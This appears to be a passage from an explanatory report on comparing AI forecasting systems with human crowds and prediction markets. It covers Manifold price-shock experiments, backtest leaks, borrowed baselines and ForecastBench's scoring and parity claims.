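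Other research suggests that the effect of seeing other people's estimates depends on the crowd. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depended on both the initial estimates and how much influence a few people had over the rest. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) used a model that reproduces the results of an earlier experiment, and similarly concluded that the crowd's initial diversity and accuracy determine whether influence helps. Conversation may also help where a bare number would not, because people can check the reasons they hear. The Good Judgment Project's teams shared their reasoning and did very well.

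Metaculus regards hiding its early crowd forecasts as only a partial remedy for copying. It has considered a leaderboard that would count only each person's last forecast before the crowd forecast appears. No experiment like Estimize's seems to have measured how much hiding improves the accuracy of the Metaculus crowd. On past questions, the middle half of forecasts spanned about 21 percentage points whether there were eight or 32 forecasters, so there is little sign that copying increases as more people answer. But a steady amount of copying from the start could produce the same pattern.

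### Random shocks to 817 Manifold markets

Rasooly and Rozzi tested how well a play-money market corrects wrong prices by introducing errors. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly chose whether to buy YES, buy NO or make no trade in each of 817 yes/no markets on Manifold. Each purchase moved the price by 5 percentage points. The purchases contained no information about the events, so traders who knew this would have had good reason to reverse them.

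All the markets had at least 10 traders, with an average of 27. AI was the most common topic, with 103 markets. The researchers excluded markets that were less than a week old, due to close within 30 days, or closely related to another market in the sample. They also excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 mana to move by 5 points, so the results may not apply to Manifold's largest markets.

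The main measure was the gap between average prices in the YES and NO groups, adjusted for small differences in their starting prices. The gap began at 10 points because the researchers had pushed prices up by 5 points in one group and down by 5 in the other.

| Time since the purchase | Gap between the groups | 95% margin of error | Share of the shock remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | | 100% |
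| 7 days | 7.5 points | ±0.9 | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | ±1.8 | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | ±2.6 | 56% |

In their plan for the experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi expected that a week after the shock, the price would still be about 3 points from where it would otherwise have been. Traders reversed a quarter of the shock in that week and only another 6% of it over the next three. After 60 days, a typical 5-point push still left a gap of almost 3 points. That figure includes 46 markets that had already resolved, where the earlier purchase could no longer affect the price. In the other 771 markets, the gap was 5.9 points.

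A shock could last because traders believed the new price or because too few of them acted on their disagreement. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, either was enough to make a shock last. The simulated traders were cautious, had equal balances and widely differing beliefs, and traded under the constant product rule. With 11 traders who did not update their beliefs in response to the price, the market had reversed only 40% of a 5-point shock by the time it settled. Each trader adjusted their position a little, but none wanted to risk enough to restore the old price.

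| Simulated market | Share of the shock reversed |
|---|---|
| 11 traders, no learning from the price | 40% |
| 31 traders, no learning from the price | 67% |
| 61 traders, no learning from the price | 82% |
| 11 traders, learning rate of 0.4 | 33% |
| 11 traders, learning rate of 0.8 | 16% |
| 11 traders, learning rate of 1 | 0% |

The real markets fit both explanations. The next table shows how much of the shock different kinds of market had reversed after a week.

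| Feature of the market | Reversed in markets with the feature | Reversed in other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |
| At least the median number of comments | 31% | 16% |

Only the difference for recent trading was statistically significant at the 5% level. All five differences were in the direction the researchers predicted, but the features overlap, since a popular question is likely to have more traders, more comments and a Metaculus version. Recent trading made the largest difference, which suggests that errors last longest when nobody is paying attention. The Metaculus result suggests that copying matters too, because traders with an outside estimate have less need to trust Manifold's price, but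 it could also reflect more interest in those questions.

If Manifold traders correct their prices by looking at Metaculus, the two platforms are not independent human baselines for AI forecasters on the questions they share.

Small random shocks barely worsen the Brier score of a well-calibrated price, because the score rises on average by the square of the shift. A 5-point shock adds 0.0025, and the part of the shock that remains after 60 days adds about 0.0008. The gap between Metaculus's and Manifold's Brier scores on their 64 shared questions was 0.023. Slow correction worsens the score much more in neglected markets, where news can leave a price wrong by 50 points.

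### The same test with a currency redeemable for dollars

On September 18, 2024, Manifold announced a second currency, sweepcash, which users could redeem for US dollars at about one to one, minus a 5% withdrawal fee. Sweepcash markets used the same website and pricing rule as mana markets, so Rasooly and Rozzi could repeat their experiment with real money while keeping most other features of the platform the same.

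The sample was much smaller because Manifold offered few sweepcash markets. Only 69 met the researchers' criteria when they began, but they eventually reached the 110 they needed. For the follow-up, they planned to drop the control group and randomly push each price up or down by 4 points, so the two groups would start 8 points apart. They chose 4 points instead of 5 partly because an early version of their paper was already circulating, and traders might have recognized a series of identical moves. They made the trades between December 2024 and February 2025, at an average cost of $15.72.

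The gap fell from 8.0 points to 5.9 after one day, 5.2 after three and 4.6 after six. The researchers had planned to follow every market for seven days, but on February 13, 2025, Manifold announced the end of sweepcash and suspended trading in most of the markets.

| | Mana markets | Sweepcash markets |
|---|---|---|
| Markets in the experiment | 817 | 110 |
| Initial gap | 10 points | 8 points |
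| Later gap | 7.5 points after 7 days | 4.6 points after 6 days |
| Share of the shock reversed | 25% | 42% |
| Share reversed in markets with trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 43% |

Across all markets, sweepcash traders corrected more of the shock than mana traders, but among recently active markets, mana traders corrected slightly more. This suggests that the first difference may come from activity rather than the currency. Rasooly and Rozzi conclude that replacing mana with sweepcash does not appear to substantially affect how easily someone can manipulate a price.

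But their data can't rule out a substantial effect. The 95% range for the share of the sweepcash shock that traders reversed runs from about 7% to 78%, so real money could have made correction much slower or much faster. If prices were equally noisy in both currencies, a study would need roughly 900 markets in each currency to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 25 percentage points, and Manifold never offered that many sweepcash markets.

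The stakes also differed less than one would expect from the currencies' names. During the main experiment, users could turn 100 mana into a $1 donation to charity, and many of them cared about this. In April 2024, Manifold announced that it would cut the donation rate by 90% but let users donate at the old rate for a short period. The number of donations to the most popular charity fund rose more than a hundredfold the following week. The experiment therefore compared money for charity with money for oneself, and cannot show what would happen if traders had nothing to gain.

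Sweepcash also offered little reward for correcting a price. In a market near 50%, a trader who knew that the old price was right could expect to earn about 60 cents by reversing a shock that had cost $15.72, which would not pay for a minute of a professional trader's time. The equivalent reward in the mana markets was even smaller, at most about 10 mana, or 10 cents for charity.

Another problem is that the researchers could randomize the direction of each push but not which questions used sweepcash. The sweepcash markets averaged 14 traders at the time of the push, compared with 27 in the other markets, but those that resolved normally ended up with more trades. The sweepcash markets also ran a year later, and some traders may have behaved differently in a new kind of market.

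An older test with real money had a very different result. Rasooly and Rozzi describe a 1998 study in which the economist Colin Camerer bet on randomly chosen racehorses to see whether other bettors would follow. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. But Camerer canceled the bets after about 12 minutes, which directly removed part of the distortion. Races also settle within the hour, and bettors probably agree more closely about the odds than Manifold traders do about an unusual question.

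### Low stakes or thin trading

Low stakes do not explain copying itself well. The students in Lorenz's experiment copied even though the researchers paid them for accuracy, and Estimize's users copied while competing for points and prizes. A larger reward for individual accuracy gives people more reason to do research, but also more reason to copy a crowd forecast that is probably better than their own. Hiding that forecast until people have answered addresses copying more directly, and the Estimize experiment suggests that this works without changing the rewards.

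Wrong prices seem to persist mainly because trading is thin. Markets with recent trades reversed far more of the shock than quiet ones, and the simulations show that having too few traders can leave most of an error in place even when nobody copies others. The evidence that cash speeds up correction is much weaker, since the apparent advantage of sweepcash disappeared when the researchers compared only recently active markets.

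The effects of stakes and thin trading are hard to separate completely, because the bigger rewards in a large real-money market could also attract enough traders to fix errors quickly. Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests the opposite for a shock of a given size, because reversing it in a large market takes more money than cautious traders with limited funds may want to risk. Nobody has yet run the experiment on a market the size of Polymarket's largest.

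An AI developer choosing human forecasts to compare with an AI's would learn more from a market's recent trading activity than from whether it uses real money. A play-money price that several people have traded on since yesterday is probably harder to beat than a real-money price that nobody has traded on for a month.

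## Comparing an AI forecast with a crowd forecast fairly

Even when compared with a busy market, an AI can look better or worse at forecasting than it is, depending largely on when the researcher records the crowd forecast and which questions are in the test.

### Forecasts from the same moment

A market's closing price reflects news that arrived long after the question opened. Suppose an AI says on March 1 that a minister has a 40% chance of resigning by June. By the time the market closes, traders may have watched the resignation speech, so their final price of 99% does not show that they forecast better than the AI did in March.

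In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) compared AI forecasts with Manifold prices from two moments. Douven asked 15 language models about 208 yes/no questions that resolved between June 2024 and March 2026, each with at least 75 traders. The models could not search the web, so they relied on training data that ended between March 2023 and August 2025, depending on the model. One comparison used each market's final price, and the other used the last price before a model's training data ended, which Douven calls the cutoff-matched price.

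| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models' forecasts | 0.266 |
| Manifold's final price | 0.098 |
| Manifold's price at the latest cutoff, August 2025 | 0.132 |

The market won both comparisons, but the matching is less exact than it appears. About 156 of the 208 questions had already resolved by August 2025, so their "matched" price was the closing price. If closing prices were equally accurate on all the questions, the market must have scored about 0.23 on the other 52 to produce an average of 0.132.

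The three OpenAI models in the study allow a cleaner comparison, because their training data ended in September 2024, when only 27 of the questions had resolved. Manifold's price at that point scored 0.204 and the models scored between 0.328 and 0.347, so the market led the best model by 0.124. Using Manifold's final price instead would have increased the lead to 0.230, with nearly half of it coming from later trading.

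When a market had no trades before a model's cutoff, Douven used its opening price, which defaults to 50%. The market still beat every model when Douven excluded these questions. But all 15 models also did worse than a forecaster who always answers 50%, so the study is weak evidence about AI systems that can read the news.

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared an AI system with the crowd on up to five dates per question. The system could search for news published up to each date. For a question due to stay open for 70 days, the dates fell about 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69 days after it opened.

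Halawi and colleagues spaced the forecast dates using each question's scheduled closing date, even if the question resolved sooner. A question about whether something will happen by December can resolve in June only if the answer is yes, so a schedule that ended in June would have given the system a hint that the answer was yes.

### Thin and personal questions

Manifold users can ask about anything. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) counted the forecasters on Manifold questions that resolved from July 2024 onwards. In each month, more than half of the questions had fewer than 12 forecasters. Many were personal questions, such as "Will I lift weights today?"

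On a question about the asker's own life, an AI can lose to the crowd because the asker knows their own plans, or beat it because nobody bothered to correct the price. Neither result is much evidence of how well the AI forecasts world events.

The usual remedy is to drop questions with few forecasters. Paleka and colleagues found that this also discards many reasonable questions that attracted little interest, especially those that resolve quickly. A question posted on Monday about a parliamentary vote on Thursday may draw only nine traders. Without such questions, a test cannot measure how well an AI handles fresh news.

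A popular question isn't necessarily a good one. Douven required at least 75 traders per question but still had to exclude one about whether someone would smoke weed before 2026, and another that resolved in favor of whichever side had the most holders when the market closed.

A filter that uses a market's final trader count can favor questions where the early price was wrong, because a market may reach 75 traders only because a surprising event drew attention to it. A researcher can avoid this by counting the traders when the AI makes its forecast.

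Halawi and colleagues removed ill-defined questions and those with little activity on Manifold and Polymarket. Their final test had 914 questions, including four from a fifth platform that isn't in the table.

| Platform | Questions | AI's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score | Crowd's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 275 | 0.134 | 0.104 | 0.030 |
| Good Judgment Open | 38 | 0.193 | 0.157 | 0.036 |
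| Polymarket | 300 | 0.172 | 0.127 | 0.045 |
| Manifold | 297 | 0.219 | 0.200 | 0.019 |
| All questions | 914 | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.030 |

The AI came closest to the crowd on Manifold. A developer who tested it only there would have reported a gap less than half as large as the one on Polymarket.

Differences in topic may explain part of this. Chandak, Goel and colleagues note in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) that Polymarket leans towards cryptocurrency prices, Metaculus towards technology, Kalshi towards sports and Manifold towards its users' personal lives. In Halawi's test, the AI nearly matched the crowd on sports, at 0.175 against 0.171, but trailed by 0.051 on economics and business. A higher share of sports questions would have made the same system look closer to human level.

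### Leaks in backtests

The safest way to test an AI is to ask it about events that have not happened yet and wait for the outcomes. Because this can take months, researchers often use backtests, in which they ask about past events and try to keep the model from learning what happened. People who forecast at the time could not have known the outcome, so any leak of it to the AI gives the AI an unfair advantage.

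Including only resolved questions in a backtest can reveal some of the answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a 2025 backtest includes this question because it has already resolved, the answer has to be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's dataset had resolved early in a way that revealed the outcome.

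Search engines can leak answers too. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Rankings can also reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

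A researcher can delete articles that mention the outcome, but the test may still be unfair. If an article was updated to include the outcome, its original version might have pointed towards the wrong answer. Deleting the article hides that misleading version from the AI, although human forecasters would have read it.

Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly news archives instead of live search engines, and withheld all articles from the last month before a question's resolution date. This makes leaks much less likely, but it puts the AI at a disadvantage against a crowd that read that month's news. A fair comparison uses the crowd forecast from a month before resolution.

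Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, partly tests how much leaks matter. Lu gathered news for 334 Metaculus questions after the fact, using a service that filters articles by date. For another 130, Lu gathered the news on the day each question opened. OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.1352 on the first set and 0.1375 on the second. A large leak should have made the first score much better. But the two sets contained different questions, and samples this small could hide an advantage of 0.03.

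A leak can change the result only if it shifts the score by more than the margin. If Halawi's system had known the answers to 3.8% of the questions, and those questions were of average difficulty, its overall score would have improved by about 0.007. It lost to the crowd by 0.030, so a leak of that size can't have changed the result, but it could account for a system's win by 0.002.

### Three claims from 2024

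Three groups reported in 2024 that AI had approached or matched human crowds. Their models are now far out of date, but later comparisons can go wrong in the same ways.

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, asked 12 models about 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament with 925 human participants. They asked each question within 48 hours of its opening, so the models could not have already seen the outcome. They compared the median AI forecast with the median human forecast from about the same time. The AI median scored 0.20 and the human median 0.19, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.85).

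But 31 questions are too few to establish a tie. The study's figures give a 95% range from the AI being about 0.07 better than the crowd to about 0.09 worse. Schoenegger and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, but it treated any difference smaller than 0.081 as equal, a range they acknowledged was wide. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* points out that a forecaster who always answers 50%, and so scores 0.25, would also count as equal to the crowd by this standard. FutureSearch has an interest in the dispute, because it sells AI-based forecasting and says much of its work would be obsolete if simple systems could beat human forecasters, but this objection depends only on arithmetic.

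Douven suggests that the AI did better in Schoenegger's study than in Douven's because a market is harder to beat than a tournament crowd. This is doubtful because the Metaculus crowd was more accurate than the Manifold market on the 64 questions Bosse compared. The information the models received may matter more. Schoenegger and colleagues gave their 12 models the full background and resolution rules for each question, and three of the models could use the internet. Douven provided a one-sentence statement and a date.

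GPT-4, one of the models Schoenegger and colleagues tested, scored 0.15 by itself, well ahead of the human crowd. They did not base their claim on this score because they had committed in advance to testing the median. The best of 12 models on 31 questions probably had some luck, so its score overstates its skill.

Paleka and colleagues show that this problem is worse when many outcomes depend on one event, such as an election. Suppose each of 100 policies has a two-in-three chance of passing if one party wins and a one-in-three chance if the other does, and the election is a toss-up. An honest forecaster gives every policy 50% and scores 0.25. One AI assumes the first party will win and forecasts 67% for every policy, while another assumes the opposite and forecasts 33%. Whoever wins, one AI can expect to beat the honest forecaster with a score of 0.22, and the other can expect 0.33. A developer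 who reports only the better of the two will seem to have found a skilled system.

Halawi and colleagues made the more limited claim that their system came near the crowd on average and beat it under some conditions. FutureSearch praised the work but objected to calling the system's Brier score of 0.179 near the crowd's 0.149, since Halawi and colleagues had described a difference of more than 0.02 as a large margin.

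The AI narrowly beat the crowd, with a score of 0.238 to 0.240 (lower is better), on the 51% of forecasts where the crowd's probability was between 30% and 70%. Its lead grew, to 0.240 against 0.247, on those forecasts that were also made on one of the first three of the five dates and for which the system found at least five relevant articles. This smaller group was only 22% of all forecasts.

The first condition removes the questions on which the crowd is most confident, including many of its best forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast between 30% and 70% has an expected score of at least 0.21, so the crowd could not have done very well on the remaining questions. A system that follows this rule also needs to see the crowd forecast before deciding whether to answer. However, Halawi and colleagues identified the conditions on an earlier set of questions, so they did not simply choose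 the conditions that favored the AI on the test set. They also found that a weighted average of the AI and crowd forecasts scored 0.146 on the full test, slightly better than the crowd's 0.149, so the AI may have added some information.

The boldest claim came from *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Center for AI Safety. The paper introduced FiveThirtyNine, a bot that used GPT-4o and a search engine. In a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, the bot put the right outcome above 50% on 87.7% of them, compared with 87.0% for the crowd, a difference of about one question.

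The bot's Brier score was initially worse than the crowd's, at 0.0999 to 0.0952. It improved to 0.0934, beating the crowd, after the bot's developers recalibrated its forecasts with Platt scaling, which converts each probability to log-odds, multiplies the result by one constant and adds another. This can correct forecasts that are consistently too confident or too cautious.

The developers recalibrated only the bot's forecasts. FutureSearch asks whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had also been recalibrated. Recalibration improved the bot's score by 0.0065, and the crowd would have needed less than a third of that improvement to match the bot's score. The crowd might not have improved that much, because Metaculus forecasts are already well calibrated.

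The final lead of 0.0018 is also tiny, adding up to 0.32 of squared error over 177 questions. If a leaked article moved the bot from 60% to 2% on one event that did not happen, its squared error would fall by 0.36, which is more than the entire lead.

GPT-4o may have known about some events after October 2023, the training cutoff that Phan and colleagues relied on. When Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o that its knowledge ran to November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15. They caution that it could have guessed, because newspapers had already discussed a possible visit. FutureSearch also cites Halawi's report that the bot's results did not hold up on a different set of questions. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming* offered to bet that the bot would do worse than advertised on future events.

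### Scores from different questions

A researcher who has no crowd forecast for a set of questions may borrow a crowd's score from another study. Lu compared o3's score of 0.1352 with the crowd's 0.149 in Halawi's test, and also cites a crowd score of 0.121 from ForecastBench. Lower scores are better, so o3 did better than the first crowd and worse than the second, but neither crowd answered Lu's questions. Lu acknowledges that the scores are not directly comparable but still concludes that models have passed the human crowd.

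The AI's and the crowd's scores should also be the same kind of average. Lu reports a score of 0.0225 for a group of experts hired by Metaculus, which makes them look six times as accurate as o3. But 0.0225 is the experts' median squared error across 157 questions, while o3's 0.1352 is a mean. A median of 0.0225 means that the experts gave about 85% to the outcome that occurred on a typical question, but it doesn't reflect how badly they missed on their worst questions. Their mean was 0.1573, slightly worse than o3's score on the larger set. The experts' questions may have been harder, so this doesn't show that o3 was better, but it removes the evidence for a sixfold gap.

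### The arithmetic of a weak rival

When all the forecasts cover the same questions at the same moments, a researcher can work out how an AI would do against a real-money market from its result against a play-money one:

AI's margin over the real-money price = AI's margin over the play-money price − gap between the two prices.

Each margin is the rival's Brier score minus the AI's, so a positive margin means the AI did better. The gap is the play-money score minus the real-money score.

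In the invented example below, traders in both markets follow 90 of 100 questions closely, but the play-money traders neglect the other 10.

| Forecast | Brier score on 90 busy questions | Brier score on 10 neglected questions | Brier score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Play-money price | 0.120 | 0.400 | 0.148 |
| Real-money price | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.120 |

The AI beats the play-money price by 0.018. The real-money price beats the play-money price by 0.028, so the AI loses to the real-money price by 0.010. Its developer could truthfully say the AI beat a human crowd, even though the AI did worse than both crowds on nine questions out of ten.

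The calculation fails if the gap between the two crowds comes from differences in the questions. In Halawi's test, the crowd scored 0.200 on Manifold and 0.127 on Polymarket, a difference of 0.073. Some of that difference probably arose because Manifold's questions were harder, since the AI also did worse on them. The AI's scores allow a rough adjustment for difficulty. It trailed the Polymarket crowd by 0.045 and the Manifold crowd by 0.019, which suggests an adjusted gap of 0.026 between the crowds. This estimate assumes that the AI handled both sets of topics equally well, and sampling error alone could move it by about 0.02 in either direction.

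Researchers seldom know the exact gap in accuracy between play-money and real-money markets. Studies of matched questions have found results ranging from a tie on football to a clear real-money advantage on some other subjects. Suppose a researcher knows only that the gap is between 0 and 0.03.

| Result against the play-money price | Possible result against the real-money price |
|---|---|
| AI loses by 0.01 | Loses by 0.01 to 0.04 |
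| AI wins by 0.01 | Anything from a loss by 0.02 to a win by 0.01 |
| AI wins by 0.05 | Wins by 0.02 to 0.05 |

If the AI loses to the weaker crowd, it also loses to the stronger one, however large the gap between the two crowds is. If the AI beats the weaker crowd, the result supports a claim that it also beats the stronger one only if its margin is larger than the biggest plausible gap.

Sampling error further weakens narrow wins. An AI that beats a play-money crowd by 0.020, give or take 0.010, has a clear win. But if a real-money crowd beats the play-money crowd by 0.010, give or take 0.013, and the two errors are independent, the AI's lead over the real-money crowd is 0.010, give or take about 0.016, which chance could explain.

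The loss Douven reports is informative because models that trail Manifold by more than 0.12 would very probably trail a better crowd too, although the result applies only to models without access to news. A win reported by Hsieh, Fu and Chen in 2024 is much less informative. They tested an AI on Manifold questions that resolved within two weeks, and FutureSearch argues that many of these markets probably had little trading. FutureSearch adds that the Manifold prices came from April 15, while the AI forecast later, with only a search engine's date filter to exclude newer information.

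This reasoning assumes that the real-money price is at least as accurate as the play-money price. That was not clearly true in Gruca's film study, where the play-money forecasts had a lower average error. On a subject like that, an AI could be less accurate than the play-money market and still beat the real-money one.

### AI inside the crowd

These comparisons also assume that the crowd consists of people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes meeting people who claimed large profits from AI forecasting systems, including one who claimed to have beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by around 25%. These are anecdotes, and people with losing bots have less reason to talk about them. But a bot that trades successfully moves the price towards its forecast, so some market prices are now partly AI forecasts. Owners of good bots have more reason to trade when they can win cash,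 so real-money prices may reflect AI forecasts more than play-money prices do.

In the simple market model described earlier, the price is an average of traders' beliefs, weighted by their balances. Suppose bots hold a share w of the money and agree with the AI that a researcher is testing. Then

AI forecast − price = (1 − w) × (AI forecast − human forecast).

If the human traders say 60%, the AI says 80% and bots hold half the money, the price is 70%.

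| Outcome | AI's squared error | Human traders' squared error | Market price's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| The event does not happen | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

If the event happens, the AI beats the human traders by 0.12 but the market by only 0.05. If it doesn't, the AI trails the human traders by 0.28 but the market by only 0.15. Bots therefore make the gap between the AI and people look smaller than it is, whether the AI is better or worse. A researcher cannot easily correct for this, because it's impossible to tell from the price alone how much of the money belongs to bots.

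Even without bot accounts, a crowd forecast can reflect AI help, because people can ask a chatbot before they forecast. In an experiment with 991 participants, an assistant that used GPT-4 Turbo improved people's accuracy by 24 to 28%. Whether the comparison should allow such help depends on the claim being tested. A company deciding whether to replace its forecasters with an AI should compare the AI with forecasters who use their normal tools. Testing a claim about unaided human judgment requires a panel that agrees to work without AI.

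An AI can also copy people's forecasts. Paleka and colleagues point to a Manifold question about whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Users had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023, so a model could find their forecasts in its training data or through a search. Halawi and colleagues used crowd forecasts to train their system. They kept only examples where the AI had beaten the crowd while staying within 15 percentage points of it, then averaged the two forecasts to produce the answer the model should learn.

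Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much an AI improves on the crowd forecast, even if it can see that forecast. This is a demanding test. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, as of August 2026, no ForecastBench entrant had reliably beaten the prices it received.

Researchers can limit AI's influence on the human baseline by using forecasts people made before AI systems were common, but such a baseline goes out of date. Hatch objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that ForecastBench's superforecaster predictions are two years old and that today's models answer completely different questions. Hatch works for Good Judgment and so has an interest in the answer, but the same objection applies to Lu's borrowed crowd score.

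## How ForecastBench scores AI against market prices

ForecastBench takes half its questions from forecasting platforms, gives many AI systems the platforms' prices, and scores the systems against those prices. It also includes forecasts from superforecasters, so it has become a main source for the claim that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters.

### A round of questions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from public data on subjects such as share prices, armed conflict and sports records. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) gives the example of whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a certain world record in a month. Entrants forecast each dataset question for up to eight dates, from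 a week to ten years ahead.

The other 250 are market questions, which take one forecast each. "Market" here covers a play-money market (Manifold), a real-money market (Polymarket) and two scored polls (Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative). Polymarket supplies most of the questions that resolve quickly. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) used the 200 market questions from two rounds in late 2025 that had resolved by April 2026. Of these, 126 came from Polymarket, 44 from Manifold, 20 from Metaculus and 10 from RAND. An AI's market score on those rounds therefore mostly shows how it compared with real-money prices.

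ForecastBench records two prices for each market question. Tournament entrants see the first, the shown price, which dates from when the Institute builds the question set, typically 10 days before forecasts are due. ForecastBench uses the second, the due-date price, for scoring. This is the platform's price on the day forecasts are due. On 3,175 resolved questions with both prices, Dominus found a Brier score of 0.0843 for the shown price and 0.0767 for the due-date price, an improvement of 0.0076.

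The tournament leaderboard allows search engines, extra training and combinations of models. A separate baseline leaderboard covers models that have no tools and do not see the market price. New entries join the tournament leaderboard after 50 days. Until then, a preliminary leaderboard ranks them on dataset questions alone.

The overall tournament score is the simple average of the dataset and market scores, so half of it involves no crowd forecast. For the superforecasters, 57 resolved market questions count as much as 521 dataset questions. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, shows the overall score by default.

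### From squared error to the Brier Index

Entrants answer different rounds, and a raw Brier score depends heavily on the questions. When Murphy compared 12 versions of an AI forecaster on 400 questions, differences between questions explained 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between versions explained less than 3%. On market questions, ForecastBench therefore subtracts the market's own error:

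adjusted score = forecaster's squared error − squared error of the due-date price.

A negative average means the forecaster beat the due-date price. In the invented example below, the question is whether a parliament will pass a budget, and it does.

| Forecast | Probability | Squared error | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 90% | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Due-date price | 80% | 0.04 | 0 |
| Shown price | 60% | 0.16 | +0.12 |

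An AI that repeated the shown price would score +0.12 here because it missed ten days of news.

The Institute tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. According to Dominus, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true rankings, compared with 0.64 for rankings by ordinary Brier score.

In March 2026, the Institute adopted a scale on which higher is better. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

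Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always answers 50% gets 50. ForecastBench adds an anchor to an adjusted score to turn it back into something like a Brier score. For market questions, the anchor is the average squared error of the due-date price across the whole pool, which was 0.0769 on August 11, 2026.

On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the due-date price had 0.1003. Their adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173, and their index is

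100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6.

An index of 75.6 doesn't mean they were right 75.6% of the time. Someone who gives a 51% chance to everything that happens and a 49% chance to everything that doesn't is always on the right side of 50%, but has an index of only 51.

The index is also not a proper scoring rule, as Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledged after readers pointed out the error. With a single question, a forecaster maximizes the expected index by answering 0% or 100%. The distortion almost disappears with ten independent questions, and entrants answer hundreds.

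Changes in the anchor are a bigger problem. The anchor rose by 37% between April and August 2026 because the newly resolved questions were harder for the market. This lowered the superforecasters' index from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and their margin over the market stayed the same.

Ratios between scores change with the anchor too. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* converted the indexes back to Brier scores of 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI, and described the AI's error as about 50% larger. With August's anchor, the AI's error would be 33% larger for the same two adjusted scores. The gap would still be 0.02, so differences in adjusted scores are safer to compare across dates than ratios.

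### The parity claim

In 2025, AI models were still less accurate than superforecasters on ForecastBench, where lower scores are better. Bastani and colleagues reported an overall score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. They extended the trend in a straight line and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues moved the projected date to May 2027.

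In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters on the tournament leaderboard. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, writes its own sub-questions and search queries, filters the results, and combines forecasts from several models.

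| Developer | One-sided p-value for a difference from superforecasters |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI (two entries) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

A p-value of 0.14 means that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in seven. That is too often to conclude that one is more accurate, but the result doesn't show that they are equally accurate either.

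Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. The Institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgment about one-off events, whereas dataset questions suit a system that can look up a lot of data.

Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions is small compared with the uncertainty. Dominus gives adjusted scores of −0.0220 for Cassi's entry and −0.0173 for the superforecasters, each with a 95% range of about ±0.017. Because the two answered different questions, their errors are roughly independent, and the lead is 0.005 ± 0.024. The AI could be anywhere from 0.020 worse to 0.029 better.

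The Institute similarly warned that the results are more consistent with AI matching human forecasters than with AI beating them, and that this could change as more questions resolve. It also said the results rely on human forecasts from 2024. Comparing those forecasts with current AI requires a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

### Good Judgment's objections

A week later, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the Institute was comparing human forecasts from July 2024 with AI systems that keep improving. Good Judgment also objected that those superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, while its own teams discuss and revise theirs. In its April article, it said that about eight superforecasters had answered each question, half the number it uses for even a basic client project, and that they had to answer many questions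 under severe time pressure.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this dispute, but its objection about teams is well supported because teamwork was part of the method that beat a market in the Good Judgment Project's randomized experiment. The lack of updating, however, affected both sides, since the AI systems could not revise their market forecasts either. ForecastBench's result is best read as a comparison with a small group of superforecasters who answered once.

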